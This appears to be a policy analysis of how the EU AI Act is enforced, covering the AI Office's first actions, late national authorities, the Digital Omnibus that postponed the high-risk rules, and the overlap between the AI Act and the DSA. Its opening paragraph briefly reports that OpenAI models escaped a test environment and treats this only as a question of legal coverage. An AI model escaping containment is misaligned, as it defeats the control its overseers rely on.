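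It is disputed whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models were in a test environment when they escaped. Uuk (2026) notes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that the New York Times therefore called the case a murky area for enforcement. But the exemption is limited, because Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that stem from the models' development. In March 2025, well before the incidents, the European Commission took the position that some duties apply during development if the developer intends to market the model. The Commission has a reasonable case for models headed for the EU market, but its position would be much weaker for a model that a company never meant to release there.

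Critics want the AI Office to go further. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from the same party as the Commission's president, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, three non-profits, including Pour Demain, urged the EU to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They also called for the means to verify what companies report about compute and test results, since the heaviest duties depend on the companies' own declarations.

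Four months is a short time to judge a regulator. The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, within months of that law's main duties taking effect, but it imposed no fines in the first year. Kutterer's warning about resources looks right, because staffing is well below outside estimates of need. It is less clear that understaffing explains the absence of stronger action, since the legal question about testing would be difficult for an office of any size.

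### National authorities

National authorities supervise far more companies than the AI Office does, and their preparations were further behind. Pinto (2025) checked the member states' progress ten days before the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating authorities, in *Who Oversees AI in the EU?*, a survey published by Kutterer's research chair at MIAI. Of the 27 states, 21 had not submitted an implementing law to their parliaments and 13 had not announced which authorities they would use. Only Denmark and Lithuania had completed the legal steps in time.

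Pinto relied on public documents, so the survey may have missed decisions that governments had made but not announced. Cyprus, for instance, had named its authorities without publishing a bill. The reasons for delay varied. In France, public bodies reportedly could not agree on how to divide the powers, while Luxembourg's bill was still before parliament.

The most recent count uses a different measure, whether states have notified the Commission of their single point of contact, the authority that represents a country's supervisors to the public and to other countries. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had done so. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, takes the figure from a European Parliament briefing. It doesn't show how many of Pinto's 21 states had since submitted a law, and a state may have chosen its authorities without notifying the Commission.

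In the plans Pinto could examine, states mostly gave the work to existing bodies, and the number of market surveillance authorities ranged from one to 13 per country. A state with many authorities can use specialists who already know medical devices or banking. But a company may not know which authority to approach, and each authority needs its own AI expertise.

Germany is an example of both the delay and the use of existing bodies. Officials had drafted a law before the early election of 2025, but the change of government held it up. The federal cabinet approved a new bill only in February 2026, six months after the EU deadline. Germany's 2026 law gives the central role to the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for telecoms, energy and other networks, which already coordinates the country's enforcement of the DSA. The financial regulator BaFin supervises AI in financial services,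 and existing product safety authorities keep their own sectors. An independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur deals with especially sensitive uses, such as policing and migration. The maker of a recruitment tool would therefore answer to the Bundesnetzagentur, while a bank's credit-scoring system would fall to BaFin. Germany avoids building a new agency, but the Bundesnetzagentur still has to find people who can examine a hiring algorithm.

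The postponement of the high-risk rules to December 2027 gives slower member states more time, but the bans on certain practices and the transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes already apply. The AI Office enforces these rules only for some systems, mainly those whose provider also made the underlying model and those built into very large platforms. National authorities are responsible for most of the rest. If a small company sells a chatbot that poses as a human, customers in a country with no working authority may have nobody to complain to. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) notes that successful enforcement depends on member states designating their authorities properly and giving them enough resources.

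## Would delay and simplification solve the problems she identified?

Because standards and national authorities were running late, the EU postponed the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. Kutterer appears to have made no public statement on the delay or the omnibus, so her view can only be inferred from her January 2024 paper. On that basis, the postponement does little to solve the problems she identified, because her paper is about GPAI models and the rules for those kept their original dates. Some less noticed parts of the omnibus come closer to addressing her concerns, especially about the overlap between the AI Act and the DSA.

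### Who bears the burden

Kutterer accepted that the GPAI rules create paperwork, but she thought it fell on the right companies. She wrote that the rules target "a small number of players" and help everyone who builds on those companies' models. The maker of a recruitment tool, for example, receives documentation it would otherwise have to negotiate for. A rejected applicant who challenges the decision has a better chance of finding out how the tool produced it. The AI Office sent its first information requests to a few dozen companies, which fits her view that the burden falls on only a few. The wider benefit depends on model developers writing documentation that smaller firms can use.

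By this reasoning, a delay to the GPAI duties would have saved a few large developers some work but harmed the many firms that depend on them. Kutterer had more sympathy for simplification. In her conclusion, she asked lawmakers to consider the "compliance bureaucracy" that model providers face and to make clear how the different laws interact. She also wanted clearer rules on liability, and mentioned two directives then in preparation. The EU adopted the one on defective products in 2024. The Commission withdrew the one on AI liability in 2025, which made the rulebook shorter but did not provide the clarity she wanted.

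### One search engine, two laws

The overlap that worried Kutterer is easiest to see in a search engine that answers questions with text from a built-in GPAI model. If the search engine has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the Commission can designate it as very large under the DSA. The company must then assess and reduce the systemic risks of its service, such as election disinformation. If the model is in the AI Act's upper tier, its developer must also assess the model's systemic risks. A false answer about an election may therefore be relevant under both laws.

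The negotiators addressed this in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. When a model is part of a very large platform or search engine, authorities should presume that the DSA's risk management also satisfies the corresponding AI Act duties. The exception is a significant systemic risk that the DSA does not cover. Kutterer thought the recital was meant to reduce paperwork, but she had three objections:

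- **Another company may have developed the model.** The presumption assumes that the search company built it. If the company licensed the model, the developer could benefit from an assessment that its customer carried out on a different product.
- **The model may not be advanced enough.** The presumption assumes high-impact capabilities. A search engine can run on a smaller model, which has no systemic-risk duties under the AI Act for the DSA assessment to satisfy.
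- **Smaller models can cause the same risks.** A modest model can also spread election falsehoods. The DSA covers that risk inside a very large search engine, but the AI Act's systemic-risk rules may never apply to the model itself.

The first objection is the most serious. A search company can test the answers its service gives, but it may not know how a supplier trained the model or how the model behaves elsewhere. A model that produces harmless search results could still help somebody plan a cyberattack through another product. The recital's exception would cover that risk only after somebody had found it.

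Kutterer disagreed with some scholars' suggestion that the DSA replace the AI Act's model rules. The scholars pointed out that developers filter a model's output much as platforms moderate posts. She replied that the DSA is designed for intermediaries, which have little control over what their users post, whereas a developer chooses its training data. She also saw a benefit in having both laws, because the AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content, which helps platforms find the deepfakes that the DSA expects them to deal with.

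The Commission has since used the DSA in this way. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X over the Grok chatbot, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This was seven months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act's GPAI rules. The overlap between the two laws creates extra paperwork for companies, but in this case it let the Commission act sooner.

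### The dispute over delay

The public argument for delay began with the missing standards. At a meeting of EU digital ministers on 6 June 2025, Virkkunen said the Commission should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if the standards were not ready in time. On 3 July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. They complained of unclear and overlapping rules and wanted the pause to cover GPAI models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused the next day. Within a week, more than 50 organisations had written to support the existing timetable, arguing that delay would weaken accountability and people's rights.

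The companies' case was weak for GPAI models, since the code of practice came out a week after their letter and Mistral itself soon signed it. The case was much stronger for high-risk systems, and EAIF's *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025), a paper written on behalf of European AI start-ups, contains the best version of it. Standards were unlikely to be ready well before August 2026, and even if they arrived in the first half of that year, companies would have only a couple of months to apply them. A small firm that started earlier might have to build its testing and quality systems twice, first by guesswork and then to the standard.

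Governments added an argument about competition. In July, just after Denmark took over the Council presidency, its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, told Euronews (2025) that there were "no sacred cows" among the EU's digital laws. In November the French minister Anne Le Hénanff said that uncertainty about the Act was slowing innovation while the United States and China led the AI race, and her German counterpart, Karsten Wildberger, also backed a delay, as Newswav's *France, Germany support simplification push for digital rules* reports. This argument is less persuasive than the start-ups' because foreign competition could justify a delay of any length, while a missing standard justifies waiting only until the standard exists.

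On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, but not the GPAI rules. It blamed the delay partly on slow implementation by member states, according to Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025). "Simplification is not deregulation," an official said at the briefing, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU to delay high risk AI rules until 2027* (2025). Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, which campaigns on financial regulation, disagreed. He told Euronews that a biased model could deny somebody a loan without their knowledge. Part of his complaint was about proposed changes to data rules, and discrimination law would still apply to lenders. But borrowers would have to wait longer for the AI Act's requirements on data quality and human oversight.

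The strongest objection to delay is that some products may never have to comply. Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, pointed out that the high-risk rules apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if their design later changes significantly. Under the final text of the omnibus, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. A recruitment tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay on sale indefinitely without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless.

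This exemption was already in the 2024 Act, but the delay gives makers of such tools 16 more months to qualify for it. The exemption's effect will depend on what counts as a significant change, since most software makers update their products often. EAIF's argument justifies a postponement, but not a permanent exemption for products sold in the meantime.

### What Parliament and Council changed

The Commission had proposed a flexible start date for the high-risk rules. They would apply six months after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, or 12 months after for AI in regulated products. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) notes that final deadlines would limit the delay to 16 months. Parliament and Council preferred fixed dates. The European Parliament's press release *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists a clear start date among the main demands in the position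 that members adopted in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45.

Fixed dates let companies plan, but the rules will now start even if the standards are still missing. The flexible version would have made little difference. With only one standard cited by October 2026, even a confirmation in December would have brought the recruitment rules forward by just six months.

Negotiators had hoped to finish in April but disagreed about products that already have their own safety laws, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They reached a deal in early May. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records. The Council approved it on 29 June. The law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force six days before the recruitment rules were due to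 apply, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

| Rules | Date in the 2024 Act | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking of AI-generated content by systems on sale before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
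| Ban on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| National regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Duties for new GPAI models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to fine GPAI providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

Lawmakers also weakened two of the Commission's simplifications. The 2024 Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. The Commission wanted to make this "AI literacy" the responsibility of governments and the Commission, as SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* explains. Under the final text, companies must still support their staff's learning but need not guarantee any particular level. The Commission also proposed ending the public registration of systems that fall within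 a high-risk area but that their makers consider harmless. Parliament and the Council kept the register but shortened the form.

### What the measures address

The three main measures address different problems, and one of them addresses none of the three listed here.

| Measure | Missing standards | Weak capacity | Legal overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later high-risk dates | Allows more time | Allows more time | No effect |
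| Softer AI literacy duty | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| AI Office supervision of AI in very large platforms | No effect | Relieves national authorities, adds to the AI Office's work | Reduces it |

The later dates give JTC 21 time to finish, but they don't speed up its process. The omnibus also adds to the work by requiring the Commission to request further standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and product safety laws together. Member states likewise get more time to set up their authorities, but no extra money. The softer AI literacy duty mainly saves smaller companies effort. Kutterer's paper does not discuss literacy, and her worry about bureaucracy concerned model providers.

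The change to supervision is the most relevant to her paper. Under the 2024 Act, a national authority would have supervised the AI system in a search engine if another company had supplied the model. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, whoever made the model. It also supervises most systems whose maker belongs to the same corporate group as the model's developer. National authorities still supervise systems in that second category in some sensitive areas, including policing, border control and parts of finance.

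The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) describe the DSA risk assessment as the "first point of entry" for the search engine. The AI Office can still investigate the search engine afterwards, even if it runs on a small or licensed model, and punish breaches of the AI Act. This partly answers Kutterer's objections, but the systemic-risk duties still apply only to advanced models, and the omnibus does not withdraw the original presumption about them.

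The new arrangement preserves some of the duplication that the omnibus was supposed to remove. The recitals allow officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. If a DSA audit of the search engine revealed a dangerous flaw in the model, the AI Office might have to request the same evidence again. The restriction does protect companies from officials who would use one investigation to gather material for another.

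The AI Office also needs staff for the extra work. It can now inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover on companies that obstruct it. It must answer national authorities within four months when they ask it to examine a suspected breach. The omnibus requires "adequate resources" for this work but leaves the amount to the EU budget. Even before the AI Office took on these systems, Kutterer had warned that supervising models would be demanding.

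Lawmakers gave more attention to the AI Act's overlap with product safety law than to its overlap with the DSA. They moved machinery out of the Act's main high-risk regime, and the Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, such as medical devices, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing law already gives equal protection, so that companies can skip the duplicate requirements. Manufacturers should save some paperwork, but they won't know which requirements they can skip until the Commission decides.

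Two smaller amendments affect matters that Kutterer raised directly. The omnibus removed the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the EU, and its recitals state that codes do not grant a presumption of conformity. The Commission now only assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result. These changes simplify the law and settle a point on which lawyers had disagreed, but they also remove one way the code she favoured could have gained more legal force.

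The other amendment concerns narrow models, about which Kutterer wanted more transparency than private contracts provide. The omnibus still relies on contracts, but it explicitly extends the contract requirement to suppliers of AI models, and authorities will be able to fine companies that do not comply. The maker of a recruitment tool will have a stronger claim to information about a narrow model's training data, although the supplier does not have to share it with anyone else.
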